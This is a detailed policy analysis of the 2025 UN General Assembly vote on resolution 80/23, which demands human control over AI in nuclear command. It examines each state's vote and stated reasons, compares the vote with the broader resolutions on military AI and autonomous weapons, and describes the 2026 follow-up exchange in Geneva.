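The complaint about balance is reasonable, but it does not fully explain a vote against the resolution. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about the benefits, but voted in favour. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities and abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could also have abstained if balance had been their main concern.

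The objection that the text was too negative also fits only one of their two votes on separate paragraphs. All three opposed the preambular paragraph on AI's technical flaws, as that objection would suggest. But they also opposed operative paragraph 4, which puts the subject on the agenda of the next session. They could have criticised the title of that agenda item for referring only to "possible risks", but they did not.

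In the last of their three sentences, the governments reaffirmed their 2022 promise in full, including the closing words that the sponsors had cut.

This sentence shows that the Trump administration reaffirmed the 2022 promise more than six months before its first restatement on the Arms Control Association's list. The United States therefore claimed a wider commitment than the one with China that the resolution attributes to it, but still voted against the resolution.

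### Opposing a text that quotes one's own policy

France and the United Kingdom voted against a resolution that quotes their own policy but barely endorses it. The Assembly only takes note of the policy, and in the preamble it urges declarations similar to the narrower Chinese–American affirmation.

Holding a policy is also different from accepting a demand. France and the United Kingdom promise human control over actions that they themselves consider critical, in decisions they call "sovereign", and they can interpret or change that promise without asking anyone. The Assembly demands control over command systems as a whole in operative paragraph 1, and a government that voted for this demand would find it harder to deny other states a say in whether it complied. The Assembly also wants states to publish policies that put human control into practice (operative paragraph 2). These differences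 would be a respectable reason to vote no, but the three governments did not mention them.

All three voted against operative paragraph 4, which suggests that they also wanted to keep nuclear command off the Assembly's agenda. On 3 November the United States asked the sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to submit them every two or three years, to avoid "the same contentious votes every year". It also argued that disarmament was suffering from the failure of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control, not from a shortage of conferences, working groups or joint statements.

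France and the United Kingdom did not join that statement, so it is direct evidence only of American thinking. But neither opposed that session's broader resolution on military AI, which provided for further exchanges among states. They seem to have been willing to let the Assembly discuss military AI in general, but not regularly revisit their nuclear command systems.

The American vote against the resolution is the most puzzling, because the United States had been making one of the same requests eighteen months earlier. In the paragraph that quotes the affirmation by China and the United States, the Assembly urges other governments to make similar declarations. The United States was asking for such declarations in 2024, when Dean called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour".

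In voting against L.56, the United States more likely objected to the General Assembly setting the terms than to the principle of human control, which it reaffirmed the same day. The change of administration in January 2025 is the obvious explanation for the vote, and Klare sees it as consistent with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. But the American warning he quotes, about a "global governance regime" for AI, came in an explanation of the vote on the broader military AI resolution, and the United States did not apply it to L.56. The change of administration also cannot explain why France and the United Kingdom voted with the United States on L.56 but differently from it on the broader text.

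The choice of separate votes supports this reading. The three governments and Russia, which had asked for the votes on L.56, did not request one on operative paragraphs 1 or 2 or on the paragraphs that quote existing affirmations. Such votes would have required the three Western powers to endorse parts of a resolution they opposed, vote against their own words, or abstain. As a result, no nuclear-armed state has voted specifically for or against the demand for human control.

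### Israel and North Korea

In committee, Israel voted against Mexico's draft, L.56, as a whole and against both paragraphs put to a separate vote. It explained its votes on nuclear drafts twice but did not mention L.56 either time. On 30 October it spoke about two resolutions on the Middle East and one on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and on 3 November it spoke about fissile material and nuclear testing.

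Israel's refusal to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons probably explains its silence, but not its vote. An abstention would have revealed just as little, and Israel did abstain that afternoon on the resolution about victims of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, it also opposed the year's resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, so it may have been objecting to any Assembly resolution on military AI.

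North Korea spoke on 30 October against paragraphs about its own nuclear programme in three other drafts. It called its possession of nuclear weapons a sovereign right that no resolution of the committee should question. It did not mention L.56, though the same argument might have applied to a demand about how it commands those weapons.

North Korea also voted differently from the other nuclear-armed opponents. In committee, it opposed the text as a whole but abstained on the paragraph about unreliable software and the one about returning to the subject, so its main objection may have been to a part that was not voted on separately. It may have objected to the demand in operative paragraph 1, which covers its weapons, or to operative paragraph 2, which addresses "nuclear-weapon States", a term that excludes North Korea as the treaty uses it. Both are guesses. Neither Israel nor North Korea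 stated its reasons, so the sponsors had no argument to respond to.

### The link to disarmament

None of the opponents that explained their votes raised the sponsors' repeated references to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, although these could easily have given the nuclear powers a reason to vote no.

In the same joint statement, France, the United Kingdom and the United States raised such objections to other drafts. They rejected references to the ban treaty in four drafts. They criticised five for implying that any use of nuclear weapons would devastate all mankind, and said these resolutions misrepresented the balance of obligations in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also rejected a passage in the New Agenda Coalition's resolution that described nuclear umbrella arrangements as "hastening nuclear decision-making". L.56 also deals with the time available for nuclear decisions,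 but it attributes the shortening of that time to AI, and the three governments did not challenge this. Its sponsors had also avoided the most predictable objection by leaving the ban treaty out of the text.

The three governments' votes on Japan's resolution are better evidence than their silence. In that resolution, the Assembly also asks for measures "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", but only China, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia voted against it in the plenary. The United States abstained in committee, citing differences over several paragraphs, including those on gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. France said it would abstain because of a reference to the ban treaty. So the phrase about total elimination was not enough by itself to make any of the three vote no.

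The comparison is most informative for France, which abstained on a resolution that mentions the ban treaty but opposed L.56, which does not mention it. France probably voted against L.56 more because of the Assembly's interest in nuclear command than because of disarmament.

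## The states that abstained or voted in favour, and their reasons

Forty-four states abstained on resolution 80/23, but only China, India, Japan and Pakistan explained their abstentions to the First Committee. India and Japan thought the text paid too little attention to AI's possible benefits, and Pakistan thought it covered too few of the dangers. China's reasons resembled those of the nuclear powers that voted no. Most of the other abstainers are allies of the United States. The supporters came mainly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and included one state under the US nuclear umbrella, Australia.

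The counts by state in this section come from the committee's roll call of 31 October 2025, published by the UN General Assembly. The plenary tally in December was almost the same.

| Abstainers | Number | Explained their vote on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed: China, India, Pakistan | 3 | All three |
| NATO members without nuclear weapons | 29 | None |
| Other umbrella states: Belarus, Japan, South Korea | 3 | Japan |
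| Others: Bhutan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Fiji, Georgia, Marshall Islands, Monaco, Mongolia, Serbia, Ukraine | 9 | None |

Belarus counts as an umbrella state because Russia has extended its nuclear protection to it and says it has stationed nuclear weapons there.

### China

China abstained on the whole text and on both paragraphs put to a separate vote, although the preamble takes note of its 2024 affirmation with the United States. Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon States, but Russia and the three Western powers had given different reasons.

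China's comments on Japan's disarmament resolution, made a day before the vote, suggest a more specific objection. According to UN Transcripts, China complained that some countries were trying to turn nuclear transparency measures into uniform standards. It argued that each state should take such measures voluntarily and according to its own circumstances, and said it would vote against two paragraphs on the subject.

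Operative paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23 raises the same problem for China. In it, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon States to adopt and publish policies on human control, and the word "voluntarily" does not apply to that request.

The 2024 affirmation is also much narrower than operative paragraph 1, so China could stand by it and still refuse to vote for the resolution.

These differences would equally explain a vote against the text. China's other votes that afternoon suggest why it abstained instead. Russia voted against the New Agenda Coalition's disarmament resolution, the resolution on a meeting about helping victims of nuclear weapons, and Mexico's draft. China abstained on all three, perhaps to avoid opposing the many developing countries that supported them, although it did not give this reason.

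### India and Pakistan

India explained its abstention on 3 November. According to UN Transcripts, it accepted that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it called the subject very complex and wanted more discussion, including of concepts that states still understand differently. It added that AI could improve nuclear command systems and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

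India made both Russia's complaint about undefined terms and the Western complaint about neglected benefits, but it abstained, while those governments voted no. Unlike Russia, it did not dispute the General Assembly's right to discuss the subject.

On 24 February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, repeated the assurance at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, saying that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) reports that India also asked for human judgement in military uses of AI more generally, to comply with the law of war and reduce operational risks. India pointed to its framework for trustworthy AI in defence, based on reliability, safety and transparency.

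Ballawar, who used to work with India's foreign ministry, sees a "clear conceptual alignment" between this statement and the resolution. Under both, humans should make the final decision. But India's sentence does not cover who controls warning, advice or communications, so its scope is close to that of the Chinese–American affirmation. India had already given the same assurance when it explained its abstention, so the Geneva statement does not show that its position had moved towards the resolution.

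Ballawar also writes that both India and the resolution recognise AI's potential in early warning. However, the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, which was one of India's reasons for abstaining.

According to Ballawar, India abstained because the text did not fully reflect the security concerns of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and risked creating unequal obligations. India often makes this argument about nuclear resolutions. It voted against the New Agenda Coalition's text partly because that text called on India to join the treaty. But India did not use the argument against Mexico's draft, where it would have been awkward because, if "nuclear-weapon States" has its treaty meaning, the Assembly asks less of India than of China. India might still have disliked a term that denies it the status it claims.

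Pakistan's criticism went in the opposite direction. Mennesson and Harjani report that it found the resolution too narrow, because AI can create nuclear dangers outside command, control and communications. This fits its letter to the Secretary-General earlier that year, in which it warned that better surveillance could tempt a state to strike first. Four days before the vote, Pakistan told the committee that AI-enabled weapons without meaningful human control "heighten nuclear risks". (The printed statement gives the year as 2024, but it belongs to the 2025 session.)

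Pakistan also said the resolution did not account for differences in how states manage their nuclear command systems and how much they disclose about them. This objection is closer to China's concern about uniform standards. A state with a small arsenal may think it has more to lose by describing its command system, though Mennesson and Harjani do not attribute that argument to Pakistan.

In committee, Pakistan voted for the preambular paragraph on unreliable software. It was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for any part of the text that was put to a separate vote. Pakistan, India and China abstained on the paragraph that returns the subject to the Assembly in 2026.

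Mexico would find it hard to satisfy both India and Pakistan. More emphasis on the benefits of AI might win over India, while Pakistan wants the Assembly to address more of the risks.

### The umbrella states

All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons abstained. They include Germany, the Netherlands and Canada, none of which explained its vote on the draft.

Japan was the only umbrella state to explain an abstention. It recognised that the subject was important but said it had considered both the risks and opportunities of AI and the need to balance them. It also offered to continue the discussion with Mexico and others, provided the approach was "realistic and pragmatic".

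Balance cannot have been decisive for every ally, since Australia had the same complaint and voted yes. The allies that abstained probably did so partly to avoid either endorsing a demand about command systems that their protectors, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, had rejected, or opposing a principle that those protectors say they already follow. No ally gave this reason publicly.

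Five of the allies that abstained also have a more direct connection to nuclear command. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye are widely understood to host American nuclear bombs, and a demand that covers all of nuclear command, control and communications could apply to bases on their territory.

All 29 NATO members that abstained on Mexico's draft had voted against the New Agenda Coalition's resolution minutes earlier, as had South Korea. The coalition's text directly criticised nuclear umbrella arrangements, and South Korea objected that it in effect created a third category of states within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mexico's draft contained no specific requests of umbrella states.

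Unlike the other allies, Belgium, Canada and Japan voted for operative paragraph 4, which puts the subject on the agenda for 2026. They were the only states that voted for this paragraph and then abstained on the whole text. Their votes suggest that they objected more to the wording than to the Assembly discussing the subject.

Australia voted for the whole text and for both paragraphs. It told the committee that its foreign minister had recently spoken in the Security Council about the need for "human judgment and human conscience" to constrain any decision to use nuclear weapons. It welcomed the resolution as a sign that states still expect openness about nuclear policies and doctrines, but stressed that the nuclear-weapon States are responsible for managing nuclear risks and must be part of any future discussion.

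On the same afternoon that Australia voted in favour, it abstained on the New Agenda Coalition's resolution and on one about a nuclear-weapon-free southern hemisphere, so its vote did not mean that it had joined the states pressing for faster disarmament. Australia seems to have seen human control as a form of risk reduction that it could support without changing its reliance on American nuclear weapons.

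Finland and Sweden, which were long neutral, joined NATO in 2023 and 2024 respectively and voted with their new allies. The change is more visible in Sweden's case, since it helped found the New Agenda Coalition in 1998 and left it in 2013.

### The nine other abstainers

Nine states that have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear umbrella also abstained, and none of them explained its vote on Mexico's draft.

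The Marshall Islands' position is the most surprising. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, and in 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to disarm. In 2025 it co-sponsored the resolution on helping victims of nuclear weapons. But the United States is responsible for the Marshall Islands' defence under an agreement between the two countries, which may have made the Marshall Islands reluctant to support a text that Washington opposed. Micronesia and Palau have similar agreements with the United States, and neither appears in the roll call on Mexico's draft.

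Mongolia has declared its territory free of nuclear weapons and belongs to the treaty that bans them. It voted for the New Agenda Coalition's resolution but abstained on Mexico's draft and on both of its paragraphs. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so it may have been cautious about a text that Russia opposed and China declined to support. This is a weak guess, because Russia had also opposed the coalition's resolution.

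Fiji is the other party to the ban treaty that abstained. It spoke on 3 November about two resolutions on the Middle East and Japan's disarmament text, but not about AI. It had also abstained on several other nuclear resolutions that session, so its vote may have had little to do with nuclear command.

Bhutan voted for the paragraph on unreliable software but then abstained on the whole text, which suggests that it accepted the warning and had doubts about something else. It has close ties with India, but minutes earlier it had supported the New Agenda Coalition's resolution, which India opposed.

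The other five are European states or neighbours of the European Union: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Monaco, Serbia and Ukraine. Some have sought to join NATO, and Monaco's foreign policy is closely tied to France's. Their votes could reflect a general habit of following European positions. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Monaco and Ukraine had joined a European Union statement on a Middle East resolution the day before. Moldova and San Marino had also joined that statement, but both voted for Mexico's draft.

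### The supporters

Of the 115 supporters named in the roll call, 42 are African, 30 are Asian (including the Middle East), 27 are from Latin America and the Caribbean, 9 are European and 7 are from Oceania. No African or Latin American state abstained, though Argentina and Burundi voted against.

The European supporters were Andorra, Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Moldova, San Marino and Switzerland, none of which belongs to NATO. Among European Union members, the four outside NATO voted in favour, 22 in NATO abstained, and France voted against.

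Of the about 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, more than 50 voted for Mexico's draft, none voted against it, and most of the rest did not vote. Treaty parties made up slightly less than half of the draft's supporters, which also included non-parties such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland.

Mexico left the ban treaty out of resolution 80/23, which received one fewer yes vote than the treaty's own annual resolution but far fewer votes against. Reaching Critical Will gives the plenary vote on the annual resolution as 119 in favour, 45 against and 12 abstentions.

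The vote on the New Agenda Coalition's resolution shows a similar pattern. Of the 115 states that supported Mexico's draft, 113 had just voted for the coalition's text. The other two were Australia, which had abstained on it, and Tuvalu, which had not voted. Of the 44 states that abstained on Mexico's draft, 33 had voted against the coalition's. The main difference from these more demanding disarmament resolutions was that many states abstained on Mexico's draft instead of voting against it.

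The concessions may still have kept the support of some states. Switzerland told the committee that improvements made during the consultations had contributed to its yes vote.

### The supporters' reservations

Six supporters explained their votes: Australia, Egypt, Iran, New Zealand, Switzerland and Zimbabwe. Egypt's and Switzerland's criticisms were mostly about the scope of the text and the concessions in it. Zimbabwe raised the more basic problem that a rule requiring humans to control nuclear weapons could imply that using them is acceptable if a human decides to do it.

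Zimbabwe said it supported the resolution "not as a license for any use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons. It read the resolution as demanding "total and uncompromised human control" until the weapons are eliminated. Zimbabwe also wanted nuclear-weapon States to answer to the whole international community for their disarmament obligations through Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews.

Other supporters of Mexico's resolution expressed the same worry that day about Japan's resolution. New Zealand objected to the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" because it suggested that some nuclear rhetoric is responsible. Equatorial Guinea, a co-sponsor of Mexico's draft, said that there are no responsible or acceptable nuclear weapons. Neither country applied this argument to human control over AI. New Zealand welcomed Mexico's resolution and said it was pleased to vote for it.

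The objection is harder to dismiss for human control than for rhetoric. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence often present careful control as evidence that they can be trusted with their weapons, and a resolution that asks for such control could help them make that case. The sponsors' repeated references to total elimination make the Assembly's aim clear, but a government could still quote only the part about human control.

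Iran called the resolution an urgent step towards transparency and accountability. It said the text rightly stressed "meaningful human control over nuclear decision-making", a phrase the resolution does not contain. Iran hoped later versions would include its proposals, and was concerned that certain states put technological advantage ahead of collective security.

### Does reliance on nuclear weapons explain the vote?

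In the roll call, 43 of the 158 states without nuclear weapons did not vote yes, although Mennesson and Harjani see the vote as reflecting, on the surface, a familiar divide between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

A division between states that rely on nuclear weapons, either their own or an ally's, and states that do not fits much better.

| States in the committee roll call | In favour | Abstained | Against |
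|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Umbrella | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| Neither | 114 | 9 | 2 |

States that rely on nuclear weapons withheld support and all others voted yes, with 12 exceptions among 167 states. Australia relies on nuclear weapons but voted yes. Among states that do not rely on them, Argentina and Burundi voted no and nine others abstained. The Central African Republic became another exception when it voted no in the plenary.

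The number of exceptions depends partly on which states are counted as relying on nuclear weapons. If the American defence commitment to the Marshall Islands counts as a nuclear umbrella, there is one fewer. Treating every ally of this kind as an umbrella state would add five, because the Philippines and Thailand, which have defence ties with the United States, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which belong to a Russian-led military alliance, all voted yes. However, the Philippines and Thailand are parties to the ban treaty, and the three Central Asian states belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which are good reasons not to count them as umbrella states.

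The close fit is also weaker evidence of each government's thinking than it seems. NATO's 29 members without nuclear weapons consult each other and voted the same way on the whole text, so their votes are not independent. They would have voted much the same way out of loyalty to allies as out of a considered objection to rules on nuclear command.

Reliance on nuclear weapons also does not explain whether a state abstained or voted no. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed the draft, but no umbrella state did, even though three of the governments that protect them voted against it and Russia had publicly urged others to do the same.

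## How nuclear-armed states voted on the broader AI resolutions

On the morning it adopted resolution 80/23, the General Assembly also adopted resolution 80/57 on lethal autonomous weapons systems and resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain. Neither of these broader resolutions deals with nuclear command, so a state that voted for both but not for 80/23 probably had a reason connected with nuclear weapons. This description fits France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan best, and India and China less well. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed all three resolutions, so comparing their votes gives little indication of their reasons.

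### The two wider texts

Austria submitted the draft of resolution 80/57 with 30 co-sponsors, according to Stop Killer Robots. The Assembly used the resolution to call on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". The committee adopted the draft by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the plenary by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's library record lists Russia and China among the additional sponsors. This must be an error, since Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained.

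Like its two predecessors, resolution 80/57 leaves the detailed work to the expert group in Geneva. Its preamble mentions the 2024 resolution on military AI, and the UN General Assembly wanted work on that subject to complement the talks on autonomous weapons.

The Netherlands and South Korea again sponsored the text on military AI. The committee adopted it on 6 November by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Reaching Critical Will gives the same figures, so Klare's figure of 166 votes in favour is probably a mistake. The vote in the General Assembly plenary was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions.

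The Dutch delegate told the committee that the main new element was a three-day informal exchange among states in Geneva in 2026. The rest of the text therefore stayed close to resolution 79/239, which does not mention nuclear weapons. Belarus complained that the sponsors had not distinguished between kinds of weapons, such as conventional and chemical. Russia criticised more than a dozen paragraphs by number, but none of its objections concerned nuclear weapons.

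Resolution 80/58 does not refer to 80/23 and could hardly have done so. The Netherlands and South Korea submitted the draft of 80/58 on 14 October, two days before Mexico submitted the draft of 80/23, and the Assembly adopted both resolutions on the same day.

The mandate for the Geneva exchange has one indirect link to nuclear command. According to UNODA, the Assembly asked states to use the exchange to discuss the "observations and conclusions" in the Secretary-General's report. That report includes his appeal to all nine nuclear-armed states to leave any decision on nuclear use to humans. A delegation that wanted to raise nuclear command in Geneva could therefore argue that the topic was within the mandate.

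### What the sponsors said about scope

The Dutch delegate defended a gradual approach, saying that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national policies. The sponsors wanted states to define an endpoint together rather than assume a fixed one. South Korea said the exchange would cover all aspects of military AI, including opportunities, risks and implications.

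Neither sponsor mentioned nuclear weapons or Mexico's draft as a separate track. In the transcript, South Korea appears to introduce "L56", the number of Mexico's draft, along with its own two texts. This is almost certainly a slip or a transcription error, because South Korea did not sponsor Mexico's draft. South Korea and the Netherlands had both abstained on it six days earlier.

Two supporters of 80/58 thought it was too weak on human control. Egypt, a member of the core group that helped prepare the text, told the committee that states should not refer to human control "in a thinned out manner" when human life is at stake. Mexico was concerned about resistance to clear references to "significant human control", which was probably the interpreter's translation of "meaningful human control".

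### The votes of the nine

The table groups plenary votes by the subject of the resolution. The votes on autonomous weapons come from the UN General Assembly's roll calls on resolutions 78/241 (2023) and 79/62 (2024). The 2024 votes on military AI come from the voting record of the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024).

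| State | 78/241 autonomous weapons, 2023 | 79/62 autonomous weapons, 2024 | 80/57 autonomous weapons, 2025 | 79/239 military AI, 2024 | 80/58 military AI, 2025 | 80/23 nuclear command, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
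| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| North Korea | Abstained | No | No | No | No | No |

The United Nations press release lists only the states that voted no or abstained on 80/57 and 80/58, so the table counts the other nuclear-armed states as voting yes. This is a fairly safe assumption, because all nine took part in the vote on 80/23 at the same meeting. It is least certain for India's vote on 80/57, since India had not supported either of the earlier texts on autonomous weapons.

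All five opponents of 80/58 (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) also opposed 80/23. Argentina, the Central African Republic, France and the United Kingdom opposed only 80/23. Far more states abstained on 80/23 (44) than on 80/58 (5). Most of the governments that withheld support from 80/23, Mexico's text, were therefore willing to let the Assembly deal with military AI in general.

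Iran and Saudi Arabia did the reverse, voting for Mexico's draft of 80/23 in committee but abstaining on 80/58. Iran repeated its objection to the term "responsible application" and thought it premature to claim that existing international law fully applies to AI. A state could therefore support 80/23 and still object to 80/58, even if 80/58 was the milder text.

### France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan

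France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan voted for all five of the other resolutions and withheld support only from 80/23, so general hostility to UN work on military AI cannot explain their votes. A dislike of firm follow-up cannot explain the French and British votes either. Both countries supported 80/57, which looks ahead to negotiations on autonomous weapons, but opposed even the paragraph in 80/23 that put nuclear command on the next session's agenda.

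The nuclear content is the most obvious difference between 80/23 and the other texts, but it is not the only one:

- Mexico submitted its draft with five other parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea had a cross-regional core group and more than 60 co-sponsors.
- The Assembly "demands" human control in 80/23. In the texts on military AI it mostly encourages states to study and discuss the subject.
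- Resolution 80/57 refers the subject to a body that decides by consensus, and 80/58 sets up an informal exchange. Resolution 80/23 brings the subject back to the Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text over the objections of the nuclear powers.
- The sponsors of 80/58 gave the opportunities of AI much the same weight as the risks, which Egypt criticised. The title of 80/23 mentions only "possible risks".

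The difference in balance matters most for France and the United Kingdom, because their only stated objection to 80/23 was that it undervalued the benefits of AI. Their votes are consistent with that explanation, since 80/58 had the balance they said 80/23 lacked. But these four differences are hard to separate from the nuclear subject. A government may tolerate a strong verb or an unwelcome sponsor in a text on military AI but not in one about its nuclear weapons.

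For Pakistan, the votes and the stated reasons fit together well, since both of its objections to 80/23 were specifically about nuclear weapons.

### China and India

The nuclear content of 80/23 may not have been China's only reason for abstaining on it. China supported both texts on military AI, which suggests that the nuclear content made the difference, but it also abstained on all three resolutions on autonomous weapons, none of which concerns nuclear command. It may therefore be comfortable with general principles but cautious about any text on a particular kind of weapon or system. If so, China abstained on 80/23 partly because the resolution was too specific.

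India has moved towards the majority on autonomous weapons. It voted against in 2023, abstained in 2024 and apparently voted in favour in 2025. Its abstention on resolution 80/23 went against that trend, which makes it more likely that India abstained for a reason related to nuclear weapons.

India voted for 80/58 as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs to which it had a serious objection. In its written explanation, India (2025) rejected any obligations under international human rights law in armed conflict, including when states use AI, and argued that the subject did not belong in the First Committee. It could not register its main objections to 80/23 by abstaining on particular paragraphs, because neither of the two separate votes on that text covered the demand for human control or the benefits of AI.

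### The change in the American position

The United States voted for both resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. It also co-sponsored and voted for the first resolution on military AI. In 2025 it voted against the successors to these resolutions and against resolution 80/23.

In its written explanation of its vote on 80/58, the United States said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American forces. It said any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation ...", but that it would welcome talks with other countries held outside the UN.

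The resolution contains little to justify this alarm. It imposes no limit on any military use of AI, and its main new element was a meeting that the UN secretariat estimated would add about $78,000 in costs. The United States did not mention this cost. The text had changed so little since 2024 that the change of government in Washington explains the new American position much better than the wording does.

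When the United States delivered its explanation, it also rejected references to international human rights law in two paragraphs. The written version does not include this objection. India objected to the same references and still voted yes, so the objection probably did not decide the American vote.

The United States objected to UN involvement in AI, but not in digital technology generally. At the same meeting, it joined the consensus on a permanent UN mechanism for discussing the security of information and communications technology, although it criticised references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals in the underlying report.

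Taken literally, "any and all efforts" includes resolution 80/23, so the United States' general policy would have led it to vote no even if Mexico's text had not mentioned nuclear weapons. The United States also shared the specific objection that France and the United Kingdom raised, and those two allies voted no without sharing its hostility to UN work on military AI. Either reason would have been enough, so it is impossible to tell from the vote which mattered more to the United States.

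There is some evidence that the United States was sincere when it complained that Mexico had neglected the benefits of AI. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for delivery four days before the committee voted on Mexico's draft, the United States predicted that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements and improve international stability". It also argued that AI would reduce unintended harm in conflict by giving commanders a better picture of events.

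The Biden administration supported general texts on military AI in 2024, but it never had to vote on a General Assembly demand for human control over its nuclear command system. Those votes therefore do not show whether it would have supported resolution 80/23, and it might have opposed the resolution alongside France and the United Kingdom.

### Russia

Russia voted against all six resolutions, and its objections began well before 80/23. It has complained since 2023 that such texts undermine the Geneva expert group. That year, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly, it said it would vote against the first text on autonomous weapons and four of its paragraphs, and abstain on the other paragraphs put to a vote. In 2024, only Russia and North Korea opposed the draft on military AI in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications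 of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

Russia explained its opposition to 80/58 in more detail. According to UN Transcripts, it repeated its complaint that "responsible use" is a Western concept. It also considered exaggerating the risks unacceptable and argued that AI in weapons can make errors and miscalculation less likely. This is close to the complaint that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made about 80/23, but Russia directed it at a resolution that France and the United Kingdom supported.

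Russia also doubted that the Geneva exchange would be useful. It said the UN consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025 had amounted to a few states repeating well-known positions, and that the UN Disarmament Commission could discuss military AI at no extra cost.

Russia preferred to discuss autonomous weapons in the Geneva expert group, military AI in the Disarmament Commission, and nuclear command among the states with nuclear weapons. The first two bodies work by consensus, and in talks among nuclear powers Russia would have to agree to any result that bound it. Its preference for forums where it has a veto would explain all six votes, even if nuclear weapons played no part in its decisions.

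Russia gave a specifically nuclear reason for opposing resolution 80/23, arguing that AI in nuclear command was part of strategic stability. That reason may well have been sincere, though Russia's record suggests it would have voted no anyway.

### Israel and North Korea

Israel, like the United States, voted yes on military AI in 2024 and no in 2025. On autonomous weapons, it abstained twice and then voted against. Israel did not explain its vote on 80/58 or 80/23, so this change is the best available clue to the reasons for its vote on nuclear command. The change may reflect a wish to support the United States.

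Burundi had also voted for all three resolutions of 2023 and 2024 before opposing all three in 2025. Argentina voted for the earlier resolutions, then abstained on 80/57 and 80/58 and voted against 80/23. Like France and the United Kingdom, it opposed the nuclear resolution more strongly than the broader ones.

North Korea abstained on the first resolution on autonomous weapons and has voted against every text in the table since then. Its vote on 80/23 fits that pattern, so it is not separate evidence of North Korea's view on human control over nuclear weapons.

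## 2026: the General Assembly returns to the subject

Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. As of 5 December 2026, it was unclear whether any government had submitted a new draft that autumn, and any votes or explanations from the nuclear-armed states were also unknown. In June 2026, some participants in a UN exchange on military AI raised nuclear command. On 4 December, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons appealed for human control.

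### The June exchange in Geneva

From 15 to 17 June 2026, the UN's disarmament office held the informal exchange provided for in resolution 80/58. Governments and non-governmental organisations took part. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

Most of the discussion was about conventional war. Experts described software that recommends courses of action to commanders and software that identifies targets, such as the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces find targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Many participants warned that such tools speed up decisions in combat, leaving less time for informed judgement and making unintended escalation more likely.

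Nuclear command was a secondary subject. According to Klare, "some participants" warned that integrating AI into nuclear command could lead to escalation, and "numerous participants" stressed that humans, not machines, must make decisions about using nuclear weapons. He does not name the participants, so it is unclear whether they included any nuclear-armed state.

Numerous participants stressed a point that covers only the decision, which is narrower than the demand in 80/23. Their point closely resembles the Secretary-General's appeal in the 2025 report that participants were encouraged to consider, so the exchange may have strengthened the narrower idea of human control. However, Klare had summarised 80/23 itself in these narrower terms, so some delegates may have asked for more than his account suggests.

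The discussion of conventional war was also relevant to nuclear command, because a program that recommends a course of action to a field commander does much the same job as one that ranks options for a president. The participants' worry about lost time also matches a concern in the preamble of 80/23. Klare does not report that anyone made this comparison.

Participants suggested responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. None of the measures in Klare's account is specific to nuclear command. Read literally, the pledge would apply to nuclear weapons, but again only to the decision to launch them.

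Russia attended, although it had doubted in 2025 that the exchange would be useful. It firmly opposed any binding measure. The United States, one of the two governments behind the 2024 affirmation on human control, did not attend. Its absence fits its rejection of UN efforts "to assert control over AI".

Participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the General Assembly could discuss in the autumn.

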